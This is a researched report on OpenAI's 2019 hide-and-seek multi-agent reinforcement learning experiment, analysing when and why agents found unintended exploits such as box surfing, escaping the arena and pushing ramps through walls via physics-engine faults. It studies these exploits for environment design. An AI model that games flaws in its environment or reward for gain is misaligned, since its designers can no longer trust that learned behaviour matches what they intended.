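# Late-emerging exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek and other long multi-agent training runs

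## OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

In September 2019, seven researchers at OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated players, called agents, learned to play hide-and-seek. The agents started with random movements and had no instruction in the game. In the first part of the run, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The researchers then suspected that the agents had nothing further to find. But several hundred million games into the run, seekers began to stand on boxes and ride them around the arena, a move the team named box surfing. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies that emerged.

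Box surfing is an exploit, meaning a behaviour that gains reward through a feature of the environment that its designers did not intend. An environment is sound if its rules, physics and reward contain no exploits. The simulated world allowed box surfing from the first game, but the exploit was latent for most of the run because no agent used it. People who build training environments would like to know how common this is, and how much a long stretch of unremarkable training should reassure them.

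### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without showing it correct moves. At each step, the program receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, called the reward, which is high for outcomes the designers want and low for those they don't. Training then makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely, and other actions less likely.

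An agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to its actions. In hide-and-seek, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's numerical weights to increase the reward the agent collects over future time steps. An agent can therefore learn actions that earn no immediate reward, such as dragging a box to a doorway. An episode is one complete game, from the starting positions to the last time step.

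The designers' intentions affect training only through the reward and the rules of the environment. A seeker that spots a hider from the top of a moving box gets the same reward as it would on the ground, so training reinforces that behaviour too.

### Self-play and the autocurriculum

In a competitive game, training also needs opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play by the interaction of agents with copies or past versions of themselves. The idea goes back at least to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM, which played more than a million games against itself and came to rival the best human players. The Go program AlphaGo later learned in a similar way. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the learner, so players at every level meet opponents of similar skill without anyone having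 to arrange the matches.

The hide-and-seek team took the word *autocurriculum* from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), which had appeared six months earlier. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues define it as a "self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when learners adapt to one another. They illustrate this with a solitary player who places black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns this into the game of Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

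Competition can lead a learner into new situations without the learner being curious. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind call this "exploration by exploitation". The learner keeps doing what has worked so far until its opponent adapts and that stops working, which puts the learner in situations it has never met. In hide-and-seek, the part of the environment that the agents visit can therefore keep shifting even though the environment's code stays fixed.

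An autocurriculum can also stall. As Leibo and colleagues point out, players of rock-paper-scissors may cycle through the same three strategies forever, and agents that forget how to beat an old strategy allow it to return. Successful self-play programs therefore usually train against a varied set of older policies as well as the newest one. We can't infer from the concept of an autocurriculum alone whether another stage will follow the current one.

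### The rules of the game

Bowen Baker and his colleagues describe the game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Each episode has one to three hiders and one to three seekers, along with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly generated walls and rooms that agents cannot move. Because the layout changes between episodes, an agent cannot succeed by memorising a single arena.

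An episode lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 steps (40 per cent) are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move, the hiders may run away or rearrange the objects, and no agent receives any reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, each hider gets +1 and each seeker −1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight. If a seeker sees even one hider, each hider gets −1 and each seeker +1. A well-hidden hider therefore still loses a point when a seeker sees its teammate.

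The reward also includes a penalty of −10 for an agent that goes too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres on a side. OpenAI added it to keep behaviour within a reasonable space. The penalty equals ten steps of losing, so it is a strong deterrent, but agents can still leave the area.

The agents have three kinds of action:

- An agent moves by applying a force to its own body, forwards or sideways, and a turning force to rotate.
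- Grabbing attaches the agent to the nearest object for as long as it keeps hold, so that the object travels with it.
- Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can release it.

The agents have no specific action for building a shelter or climbing, and they get no reward for touching objects. An agent sees only what is in its line of sight and within a cone in front of it, which VentureBeat put at 135 degrees.

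The world runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move, collide and push against one another. The designers wrote the scoring, phases and actions by hand, and the engine calculated the physical consequences, such as what happens when a box hits a ramp at speed. Agents could therefore reach many physical situations that no one had written down or looked at. For instance, the rules did not forbid climbing on a box, although the boxes were too high to mount without a ramp.

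### The training set-up

A single policy controls all the hiders and seekers. Each agent runs its own copy of the network, with its own observations and memory of the episode, and acts independently. The agents have no shared plan and cannot send each other messages. When two hiders divide the work of closing off a room, they coordinate through what each has learned to do in the other's presence.

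To update the policy the team used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It works in rounds. The current policy plays a large number of games; the algorithm estimates for every action how much better or worse things went than expected, a quantity called the advantage; and it then shifts the probabilities of those actions up or down. The word *proximal* refers to a brake on the size of the shift. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and A is the advantage, the algorithm maximises the average of

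min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where ε is a small number and "clip" holds ρ inside the band around 1. Once a promising action has become more likely by the fraction ε, the formula offers no further gain for pushing it higher in that round. The policy changes by small steps and stays near the behaviour that produced the data. It also follows that an action nobody tried contributes nothing to the average, however well it would have paid.

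The "expected" part of the calculation comes from a value function, a second network that predicts how much reward an agent will still collect. During training, this network receives the full state of the world, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent. The extra information makes its predictions a steadier basis for judging actions. The agents still choose their moves using only their own limited view.

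OpenAI ran the experiment on infrastructure it had built for the Dota 2 team OpenAI Five and the robotic hand Dactyl. Baker told Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, that around 4,000 games ran in parallel and that the whole run took about five days. At that rate, a person could watch only a tiny sample of the play.

### The six stages

The team identified six successive strategies in the training run, each of them an answer to the one before:

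1. Running and chasing: the hiders learn to flee and the seekers learn to pursue them.
2. Fort building: the hiders push boxes together or into doorways and lock them, so that they sit inside a closed shelter.
3. Ramp use: the seekers bring a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in.
4. Ramp defence: the hiders take the ramps out of play during the preparation phase, for example by locking them at the edge of the arena.
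5. Box surfing: the seekers climb a locked ramp, step from it onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.
6. Surf defence: the hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can move, so that there is nothing left to ride.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the designers had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. Box surfing did surprise them. It grew out of the hiders' earlier success, because the seekers climbed ramps that the hiders had locked to make them useless. At stage six, the hiders learned through training to stop the seekers from using the exploit, though the environment still allowed it.

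The stages are the researchers' description of what they saw; nobody scheduled them. OpenAI cautions that reward is a poor guide to progress in a game like this, because a level score can mean either that both teams are improving evenly or that both have stagnated.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, reran the game on their own training system, with the same environment configuration, policy model and algorithm settings as OpenAI. They report the same order as OpenAI's run: running and chasing, then locking boxes, then using ramps, then locking ramps. This is good support for the first four stages, though not wholly independent, because Yi Wu belonged to both teams. Mei and colleagues treated ramp defence as the endpoint, so their result doesn't show when box surfing appears or whether it would appear again.

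*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a variation with one hider and one seeker, playing in turn, both run by a pretrained AI model that already knew in the abstract what a ramp is for. The agents saw rendered images, acted by writing short programs and passed written notes from one round of five games to the next. The hider built a shelter by the fourth round, and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth. These strategies appeared in the same order as in the 2019 run. The difference in speed is a poor measure of efficiency, as *AgentGarten* warns, because OpenAI's agents started from random weights and had to discover that objects can be useful at all. The comparison does suggest that the number of games before a strategy appears depends on the learner as well as the environment.

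### What the experiment was for

Baker and his colleagues wanted to show that competition alone can lead agents to use tools. Quanta Magazine notes that in most earlier work on the subject, tool use was itself the goal. In hide-and-seek, the reward depended only on seeing and being seen, so any use of boxes and ramps had to emerge as a way to hide or seek.

To test whether competition was responsible for the agents' behavior, OpenAI compared it with intrinsic motivation, another way of learning without specific tasks, in which agents are rewarded for novelty. OpenAI's version counted the states an agent had visited and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. These agents moved objects about with no visible purpose, and their meaningful interactions with objects decreased as the description of the state became more complex. The hide-and-seek agents built shelters, which suggests that an opponent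 gives agents a reason to put a box in one place rather than another.

The team also tested whether the agents' skills carried over to new tasks. Agents pretrained on hide-and-seek did somewhat better than the alternatives on three of five tests but worse on the other two, including shelter construction, even though they had built forts in the game. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were entangled with the game in which they had learned them. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, doubted that the project added much after the successes in Dota and StarCraft, and told Quanta Magazine, "I see no groundbreaking methods here." His criticism concerned the methods, so the observed behaviour can be just as informative even if he was right.

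OpenAI's team was building a world in which interesting behaviour could develop, and it found the exploits along the way. OpenAI describes them in a short passage on surprising behaviours, noting that agents quite often find an unintended way to use the environment or its physics engine. The experiment was not designed to test whether an environment is sound. Such a test would train agents many times in an environment with known exploits and record when they first used each one.

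## Four unintended behaviours and when each appeared

Besides the six stages, OpenAI briefly described four behaviours that had surprised the team, and the technology news site Packt Hub reproduced the descriptions. Seekers surfed on boxes, hiders ran off with a box and never stopped, hiders pushed ramps out of the play area, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. Box surfing was also stage five. The behaviours have different causes, and OpenAI gave a point in training for only one of them.

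### Box surfing

To surf, a seeker brings an unlocked box to a locked ramp and climbs from the ramp onto the box. It then grabs the box and pushes itself towards the hiders' shelter, and the box moves with it. Quanta Magazine points out that this lets the seeker move around and look over walls at the same time.

A person standing on a box could not move it across a real floor by walking, because walking requires pushing back against the ground. OpenAI's designers simplified movement by applying a force directly to the agent's body. The result looks much like walking while the agent is on the ground, but *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) explains that the force applies whether or not the agent is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and holds it therefore moves the box as well.

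Newton's laws show what difference the shortcut makes. Suppose a seeker of mass m stands on a box of mass M and holds on to it. F is the force of the move action, P is the pull that the seeker's grip exerts on the box, f is the friction between the box and the floor, and a is the acceleration that seeker and box share:

seeker: m·a = F − P

box: M·a = P − f

together: (m + M)·a = F − f

The grip force cancels out, so the pair accelerates whenever F is greater than the friction. A real rider could get F only by pushing backwards on the box with her feet. The equation for the box would then be M·a = P − F − f, and the two Fs would cancel in the sum, leaving no force to overcome the friction. She might jolt the box along a little by shifting her weight suddenly, but she couldn't ride it across a room.

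The same sum holds for an agent that stands on the floor and drags a box, which is how the designers meant grabbing to work. When the seeker stands on the box, the only difference is that the seeker's weight adds to the friction. Surfing therefore required no new action. The seekers combined moving and grabbing, both available from the first game, in a position where the designers had not expected them to.

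The manoeuvre can greatly increase the seekers' reward. If a seeker gets a hider into view with 100 steps left and keeps it there, every seeker receives +1 instead of −1 on each of those steps, a difference of 200 points per seeker.

Surfing also depended on how the hiders had dealt with the ramps. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* describes a different defence, in which the hiders took the ramp into the fort before closing it. A seeker then has no ramp to climb and so cannot get onto a box.

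### Endless running

According to Packt Hub, hiders will "in rare cases" learn to take a box and run with it endlessly unless the designers add an explicit penalty for leaving the play area. Baker and colleagues add that the fleeing hiders used the boxes as shields.

Seeing depends on line of sight, so a hider on open ground needs a box as a shield to stay hidden, however far away the seekers are. The preparation phase gives the hider a long head start, and for the rest of the episode it has to keep the box between itself and the seekers.

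The designers intended the game to be played inside an arena, but without the penalty, neither the rules nor the reward kept the players there. Leaving involved no odd force or engine fault. A hider that could leave had less reason to learn to build the forts the researchers hoped to see.

"In rare cases" could mean a few games in every training run, or a few training runs out of many. The wording that hiders "will learn to" do it fits the second meaning better. If so, most runs without the penalty would have given no sign that it was needed.

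### Ramp removal and ramp launching

Hiders also found a way to get rid of ramps. Engadget describes them shoving ramps through walls at a certain angle, and Benson specifies the outside walls. OpenAI attributes the trick to contact physics, the part of a simulator that handles objects touching.

A physics engine such as MuJoCo advances every object by a small time step, finds objects in contact and applies forces to keep them apart. MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so a hard push can make two objects overlap slightly before the opposing force stops them. If an agent keeps pushing a ramp into a wall at an angle where only a thin edge meets the surface, the overlap may grow until the shortest way out is on the far side, and the engine then pushes the ramp out there. Video games have similar failures. This explanation would fit the press descriptions, but it is a reconstruction, because OpenAI named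 the cause without describing the sequence of events.

Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator prevented things that are impossible in the real world, such as agents walking through walls. That protection failed for at least the ramps when an agent pushed them in the right way.

Ramp removal serves the same purpose as ramp defence and works better, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp but can't use one that is outside the walls. If hiders had removed the ramps in every game, seekers could never have got onto a box, and box surfing could not have developed.

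Seekers had their own ramp trick. In a tweet from 17 September 2019, embedded by Tech Monitor, OpenAI said that seekers can launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. From the air, a seeker can look down at hiders behind a wall. It can presumably also steer in the air, because the move action works off the ground.

Part of this could be ordinary mechanics, since a skateboarder who rides fast up a ramp also leaves the top of it. Conservation of energy offers a test. A body moving at speed v can rise by at most

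h = v² / 2g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 3 metres per second that is about 46 centimetres, plus whatever the agent's own push contributes on the way up. A higher jump would mean that the engine had created energy out of nothing, which can happen when it forces apart two objects that overlap too deeply. OpenAI's descriptions include no speeds or heights, so nobody can run the test from the published record. But OpenAI did announce that its agents had ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics", in another message that The Sociable reproduces. Baker and colleagues likewise mention agents that took advantage of inaccuracies in the simulation. An engine fault is the more likely explanation.

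### What counts as an exploit

All four behaviours are exploits because they gain reward in ways the designers did not intend, but preventing each one would require correcting a different problem.

Box surfing arose from the action rules. The move and grab actions worked as coded, but the designers had not foreseen what the two would do together when an agent was on top of a box. Endless running was possible because the designers assumed that agents would stay in the arena and, in that version, wrote nothing to keep them there. Ramp removal, and probably ramp launching, came from errors in how the simulator modelled physics.

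Finding these causes takes different kinds of inspection. Someone who considered how the move action works when a seeker stands on a box could have predicted surfing by working through the three equations above by hand. Someone who asked what happens at the edge of the arena could have predicted endless running. A simulator error is harder to foresee, because it doesn't appear in the code that describes the arena, the actions and the reward. Designers usually have to simulate many different collisions to discover that a wall lets objects through.

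The boundaries aren't sharp. Surfing could be called a missing constraint, because no rule stopped an agent from grabbing the box it was standing on. It could even be called a simulator error, because no real body can drive itself forward without pushing on something, though the engine correctly calculated the motion from a force that was itself wrong.

It is debatable whether box surfing should be called an exploit. People often use the word for cases in which a program collects reward without doing the task its designers set. Here the seeker's task is to see the hiders, and a seeker on a moving box does see them. The hiders that removed ramps were harder to find, and the ones that ran away with a box were out of sight. In all four cases the reward accurately reflected who had seen whom.

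A behaviour can also be surprising without being an exploit. Quanta Magazine mentions a program for shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess, that beat human players by moving its king to the middle of the board, which people tend to avoid. This wasn't an exploit, because the inventors of shogi meant kings to be able to move there. Box surfing, by contrast, relies on a force that OpenAI's designers gave agents to move around on the floor, and they did not mean it to propel a box with an agent on top.

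In the paper, Baker and colleagues list box surfing with the fleeing hiders and the abuse of the physics engine. They treat all of these as small inaccuracies in the design and call for research into environments without such "unwanted behaviors". Yet Baker told Quanta Magazine that, although the team hadn't expected box surfing to happen, "it was exciting when it did".

The two statements are compatible. Baker was excited that a simple learning process had found a strategy its designers had not thought of, while the paper's complaint is about the simulated world in which the process found it. OpenAI hoped that competition would produce skills that carry over to physical reality, and a skill that depends on an impossible force doesn't. Danny Lange, then vice president of AI at the video game company Unity Technologies, told Quanta Magazine that the project "replicates behavior you see in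 a real, living being". That reasonably describes barricading a door or putting a ramp against a wall, but it fits box surfing, the experiment's most famous result, poorly.

So surfing is both an exploit of the environment and a legitimate way to win the game. A definition that required the reward and the goal to differ would exclude it and the other three behaviours, leaving no term for them. But the wider definition depends on the designers' intentions, which they seldom write down in full beforehand. Someone who decides only after seeing a behaviour whether the environment was meant to allow it can therefore decide either way.

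### The timing record

Baker and colleagues report that hiders learned to build forts after about 25 million episodes, seekers learned to use ramps another 75 million later, and hiders learned to defend against ramps 10 million after that. They date box surfing to 380 million episodes from the start of training.

The change of method may explain some of the disagreement in the press. Engadget reports that seekers used ramps after 75 million games and hiders responded after around 85 million, which matches treating the 75 million as a total. *Ready or Not*, a short article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts surfing at around 450 million games, some 70 million later than the paper does. Quanta Magazine places surf defence close to 450 million, so the article may have combined the last two stages.

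| Stage | Baker and colleagues | Quanta Magazine | Engadget | *Ready or Not* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | from the start | from the start | first several million |
| Fort building | about 25 million | about 25 million | 25 million | around 22 million |
| Ramp use | 75 million later (about 100 million) | 75 million later (about 100 million) | 75 million | roughly 100 million |
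| Ramp defence | 10 million later (about 110 million) | 10 million later (about 110 million) | around 85 million | a few million after ramp use |
| Box surfing | 380 million in total | almost 390 million | no count | around 450 million |
| Surf defence | no count | 458 million | no count | "eventually" |

The paper is the best source for box surfing, and its figure of 380 million is within 3 per cent of Quanta's "almost 390 million". Only Quanta gives a specific figure for surf defence, 458 million. That figure is plausible because the conference version of the paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), plots the run on an axis extending to 500 million episodes, and Engadget and Benson describe a run of nearly 500 million games.

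These counts most likely record when a strategy became common enough for the researchers to recognise it. A seeker may have accidentally moved a box while standing on it much earlier, in one of thousands of simultaneous games, without anyone noticing or the policy changing much. The 380 million figure probably marks when surfing became common among seekers, so it is only an upper bound on when surfing first happened.

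Baker and colleagues also report that their default set-up took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, about 20 per cent more than the 110 million episodes that the intervals add up to. The two numbers may come from different runs, or from different ways of deciding that a stage has begun. Either way, readers should allow a margin of at least that size for every count in the table.

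The second figure is useful because it comes with a time. It implies about 3.9 million episodes an hour, and at that rate 380 million episodes take

380 ÷ (132.3 ÷ 34) ≈ 98 hours

or just over four days. The calculation assumes that the computers kept up the same pace throughout, and there is a way to check it. At the same rate the hiders would have reached surf defence, at 458 million episodes, after about 118 hours. That fits the five days, or 120 hours, that Baker gave Benson for the whole run. With about 4,000 games in parallel, each game would have taken a little under four seconds to simulate.

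The other three behaviours have no comparable record. Endless running occurred in a version of the environment without the boundary penalty, so it is not part of the sequence of six stages. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's descriptions give a count for ramp removal or ramp launching, and the press coverage is no more precise. Engadget says the agents "eventually" learned to push ramps through walls, and Benson says they worked it out "at one point". Tech Monitor does not say when in training ramp launching appeared.

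In a later account, Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021), the hiders counter the ramps by throwing them out of the playing field before the seekers start surfing. But the article puts ramp removal where the paper puts ramp locking, and it doesn't mention locking. It probably merged the two, so it is weak evidence for when ramp removal began.

The six stages allow a better guess. At 380 million episodes the seekers were climbing ramps that the hiders had locked but not removed, and the hiders later responded by locking the boxes. Neither behaviour would make sense if the hiders had been routinely removing the ramps, so ramp removal was rare or absent around that time in the published run. Ramp launching seems to need a ramp that a seeker can set at the right angle to a wall, and from about 110 million episodes on, the hiders were locking the ramps before the seekers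 could touch them. If launching occurred in that run, it probably came in the short period between ramp use and ramp defence, long before surfing.

Both behaviours may also come from earlier versions of the environment. OpenAI introduces its surprising behaviours as lessons "learned along the way to this result", and the paper's list of contributions credits Glenn Powell with helping to design "the final environment", which implies there were others. The record shows only box surfing appearing after hundreds of millions of games, though people sometimes cite the project as if all four exploits appeared that late.

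### Three meanings of "late"

Box surfing was late in three senses. It appeared after many episodes, after many other strategies, and after the designers thought the run was over. Another behaviour could be late in one of these senses but not the others.

Surfing appeared about three quarters of the way through a run of nearly 500 million episodes. The earlier stages had followed one another at intervals of 25, 75 and 10 million episodes, but surfing took another 270 million, 3.6 times the longest previous wait. At the rate calculated above, that is almost three days without a new strategy. A team that ended the run after 72 hours would have seen the hiders lock up the ramps on the second day and recorded only four stages. These episode counts mean little outside this experiment, because the number of episodes a strategy needs depends on the algorithm, the batch size and the difficulty of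 the game.

Surfing was the fifth of six stages, but it was less late than that suggests because it was the seekers' next successful response after the hiders learned to defend the ramps. Its position also depends on how the researchers divided the behaviour into stages. If they had counted locking the ramps and taking them into the fort separately, surfing would have been sixth of seven. The stage count does reflect surfing's dependence on ramp defence. Seekers had little reason to ride a box to a shelter while they could still carry a ramp there, so surfing gave them no advantage until the hiders had made the ordinary use of ramps impossible.

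The third meaning concerns what the researchers expected. Baker and colleagues write that they originally believed ramp defence would be the last stage, and that two more strategies then surprised them. They describe the hiders in that stage, the fourth, as locking away what seems to be the only tool the seekers have, which shows why they expected no further stages. However, the seekers could also use boxes. Boxes had been in the arena from the beginning, and any seeker could grab one that the hiders had not locked, but until then they had served as building material for the hiders. The researchers had considered only the uses of each object that they had seen or imagined, but the simulator allowed others.

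In stage six, the hiders lock all the boxes, which *Ready or Not* calls their "final, unbeatable strategy". Baker and colleagues write more cautiously that the space of strategies is limited and that the current environment will probably not produce more than the six already seen. They may well be right, since a seeker that can't move ramps or boxes has few options. But they had reasoned in much the same way about ramp defence, and another 270 million games showed they were wrong.

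The designers' expectation is the most important of the three for someone deciding when to stop watching a training run, because the decision depends on it. It is also the hardest to measure. Other researchers might have anticipated surfing, in which case the exploit would not have been late in this sense, even though it would have appeared at the same episode.

This report's definition of a late-emerging exploit also requires that the environment looked sound during the long stretch before it. The published accounts don't establish whether box surfing meets this requirement, because they don't date the two ramp exploits. If hiders had already pushed ramps through walls in that run, or seekers had already launched themselves off ramps, the researchers knew well before 380 million episodes that their environment had faults, and box surfing was one more. If both tricks came from earlier versions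 that the team had since repaired, the final environment may have looked sound for four days.

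## Why box surfing took 380 million games to appear

A seeker could have surfed on a box in the first game, because the boxes, ramps and flawed move action were there from the start. Any of three causes could have delayed the exploit.

Random exploration is slow when a behaviour takes several steps in the right order and only the last step is rewarded. The agents explored by randomly varying what they already did, so a seeker had to complete the whole surfing sequence by chance before training could reinforce any of it.

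An exploit takes longer to appear when one of its steps requires a skill the agent hasn't yet learned. The boxes in hide-and-seek are too high to mount without a ramp, so a seeker has to learn to climb ramps before it can box surf.

A lack of incentive can delay an exploit that agents are able to carry out. Box surfing helps the seekers only when the hiders have shut themselves in, locked the ramps and left at least one box unlocked. Until then, it is easier for the seekers to carry a ramp to the shelter.

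A simplified formula relates the three causes. If p is the chance that a surf happens in an episode and A is its advantage, meaning how much more reward it brings than the seeker would otherwise expect, then

strength of the lesson per episode ≈ p × A

Bad luck and missing skills both make p, the probability of the behaviour, small. A missing incentive makes A, its advantage, zero or negative, so training either leaves that probability unchanged or lowers it, even if the behaviour happens often.

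The skill and the incentive for box surfing also had to arise in a particular order. Seekers learned to climb while the ramps were loose, because climbing got them into shelters, but they had no reason to surf until the hiders locked the ramps. If the hiders had locked the ramps from the first game, the seekers might never have learned to climb.

### An illustrative calculation

The following chances are invented, since nobody has published the real ones. Suppose surfing takes four steps:

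| Step | Chance before seekers can climb | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Drag an unlocked box to a ramp | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Climb the ramp and get onto the box | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Grab the box while standing on it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ride to the shelter and see a hider | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All four in one episode | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

At the lower rate, a run of 500 million episodes would contain about five surfs. At the higher rate, the 270 million episodes between ramp defence and box surfing would contain about 270 surfs.

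The chances of completing each step of an exploit multiply, so one new skill can make the exploit a hundred times more frequent, even if the agent learned that skill for another purpose. The seekers learned to climb ramps to get into shelters, which also made box surfing easier.

Surfing is useful only when the hiders have locked the ramps, because otherwise the seeker has an easier way in. If they lock the ramps in only one game out of ten, a rate of one surf per million episodes falls to one useful surf per 10 million.

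The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that seekers get no reward before the last one. Neither assumption is quite right. A seeker that is good at placing ramps is probably also good at placing boxes, and a seeker on top of a box may see over a wall before it reaches the shelter. Both effects would make surfing easier to find than the table suggests.

### How little a rare success teaches

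Even after a seeker surfs successfully, the behaviour may not spread, because one success would be a small part of the training data. The appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* gives enough detail to estimate that share.

The training program cut the games into chunks of ten time steps and collected 320,000 chunks in a buffer. An episode of 240 steps fills 24 chunks, so the buffer held roughly 13,300 episodes. If it stored each agent's experience separately, a typical game with four agents took four times the space, and the buffer held about 3,300. If agents surfed once per million episodes, one in 75 buffers of 13,300 episodes would contain a surf. A surf lasting 60 time steps would fill six of the 24 million chunks in those million episodes.

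The program also discards its data quickly. Each optimisation step consists of 60 small updates, each computed from a batch of 64,000 chunks, for a total of about twelve passes through the buffer. The program uses a chunk for at most four steps, because the algorithm needs data from a policy close to the current one. By the time an agent surfs again, the program has long since discarded the six chunks from the last surf, and updates based on ordinary play may have undone their effect on the policy.

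A further problem is deciding which actions deserve the credit. The program estimates the advantage of an action at time t from the surprises that follow it:

A(t) = δ(t) + (γλ)·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

Here δ, the surprise at a single step, is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value predicted beforehand. OpenAI set γ to 0.998 and λ to 0.95, so each further step multiplies the weight of a surprise by about 0.948. A surprise 20 steps later keeps 34 per cent of its weight, and one 60 steps later keeps 4 per cent. A seeker that fetches a box and sees a hider 60 steps later gets very little direct credit for fetching it. The credit increases if the value function, the network that predicts future reward, has already learned that standing on a loose box is a good position, but the value function also needs examples to learn this.

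This helps to explain why batch size matters. Each update averages the pull of all the chunks in its batch. If a share q of the chunks comes from successful surfs, each pulling with strength g, the expected pull towards surfing is q·g for any batch size. The random scatter of the average falls as the batch grows, so that for a batch of B chunks

signal ÷ noise = q·g·√B ÷ s

where s is the scatter of a single chunk. A batch of 64,000 gives a signal √8, or about 2.8, times clearer than a batch of 8,000. The larger batch is also less likely to miss the surf altogether. If a buffer contains six surfing chunks, a random batch of 64,000 includes at least one of them about 74 per cent of the time, and a batch of 8,000 only 14 per cent.

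Proximal policy optimisation's limit on each policy change explains much less of the delay. OpenAI set the limit at 0.2, so an action's probability can usefully grow by about a fifth per round, or a hundredfold in 26 rounds. Even if every round used an entirely fresh buffer, this would take about 350,000 episodes, a tiny fraction of the 270 million between ramp defence and surfing. Once surfs were frequent enough to shift the policy consistently in one direction, the seekers could have learned the behaviour quickly.

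### Set-ups that stopped earlier

The team ran ablations, repeating the training with one component changed or removed at a time. Several of these runs stopped well before box surfing.

With the default batch of 64,000 chunks and a network of 1.6 million parameters, the agents reached ramp defence. With a batch of 32,000, they needed only slightly more episodes, though more hours. With 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it. The paper describes these two runs as never converging, while OpenAI's post says only that they did not reach ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes". Neither account gives that number, so a much longer run might have succeeded. Within that limit, though, the change between 32,000 and 16,000 was abrupt.

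The value function mattered as much. When the team gave it only what the agent itself could see instead of the full state of the world, with the same computing budget, the agents never got past ramp use. This fits the credit problem described above. A seeker that has to set up its success many steps in advance depends on the value function to estimate how promising its position is, and that estimate is poor if it leaves out whether a hider is crouching behind the wall.

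Other changes slowed the agents' progress without stopping it. Agents with separate networks, instead of one shared by all, still reached all six stages but took more episodes. A simpler network, which pooled the information about all objects instead of weighing them by attention, also needed more games, although each game took less computation. Baker and colleagues add that the minimum number of elongated boxes, or a lock that only the individual agent can release, can "drastically increase" the experience required. Details that may look harmless to a designer can therefore change how long an exploit stays latent.

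The team also varied how much the arena changed from one game to the next, with the batch size held constant:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shape | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
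| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

All three versions with random walls produced box surfing and the defence against it, even with one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shape, but none of the versions without walls did.

In two of the two-stage versions, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Without a fort to climb into, the seekers have little use for a ramp, so the hiders have no reason to lock the ramps and surfing has no purpose. An early strategy that works well enough can therefore prevent the later strategies that would have developed from an alternative.

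Baker and colleagues call discovering tool use a difficult exploration problem, because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward. They found that varying the arenas helped, even though the agents had more kinds of arena to learn. One likely reason is that a few random layouts are unusually easy. Suppose a box starts right beside a ramp in one game out of a hundred. In the illustrative calculation, the chance of the first step rises from 0.01 to 1 in those games, and the average over all games roughly doubles. Seekers could learn to surf in the easy layouts first, then extend the behaviour to harder ones.

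The small-batch runs and the run with the restricted value function kept the same physics and move action, so box surfing was possible in all of them. But the hiders never learned to lock the ramps away, so the stage in which box surfing appears never began. A researcher watching these runs would have seen no sign of it. The same is true of the three two-stage versions, though their arena had also changed.

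In the version with four stages, seekers had learned to use ramps and hiders learned ramp defence, but surfing did not appear. The seekers had the skill and the incentive, so something else must have been missing. Baker and colleagues don't give the run's length, so they may have stopped it sooner. Or the hiders, with no walls to build against, may have needed more of the boxes for their fort and left fewer to ride.

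These ablations are limited evidence about the wait for box surfing. The main result averages only three independent training runs. The comparisons of batch size, model size and network design measure the time to ramp defence, and the value function comparison measures the time to ramp use, so none of them measures the effect on box surfing itself. The table on randomisation gives the number of stages but no episode counts.

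### Time to complex behaviour in OpenAI's other games

The paper's appendix has better evidence of how a small change in a game affects how long a complex behaviour takes to appear. The evidence comes from two variants that the press mostly ignored.

In the first, hiders earn extra reward for eating food inside a central square. Each pellet disappears when eaten and another appears somewhere else in the square, so the hiders need a fort large enough to enclose the whole area. They learned to build one after 15 billion samples when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, and after 45 billion when the sides were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders built only a small fort and ignored the food.

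Making the sides of the square 20 per cent longer tripled the time the behaviour took to appear, and lengthening them by a further 25 per cent prevented it altogether. This fits the idea that hiders find the behaviour by chance, because a larger fort needs more boxes placed correctly before they receive any food reward. Hiders may also have had less incentive to build a large fort, since a small one already kept them safe and a failed attempt at a large one could expose them.

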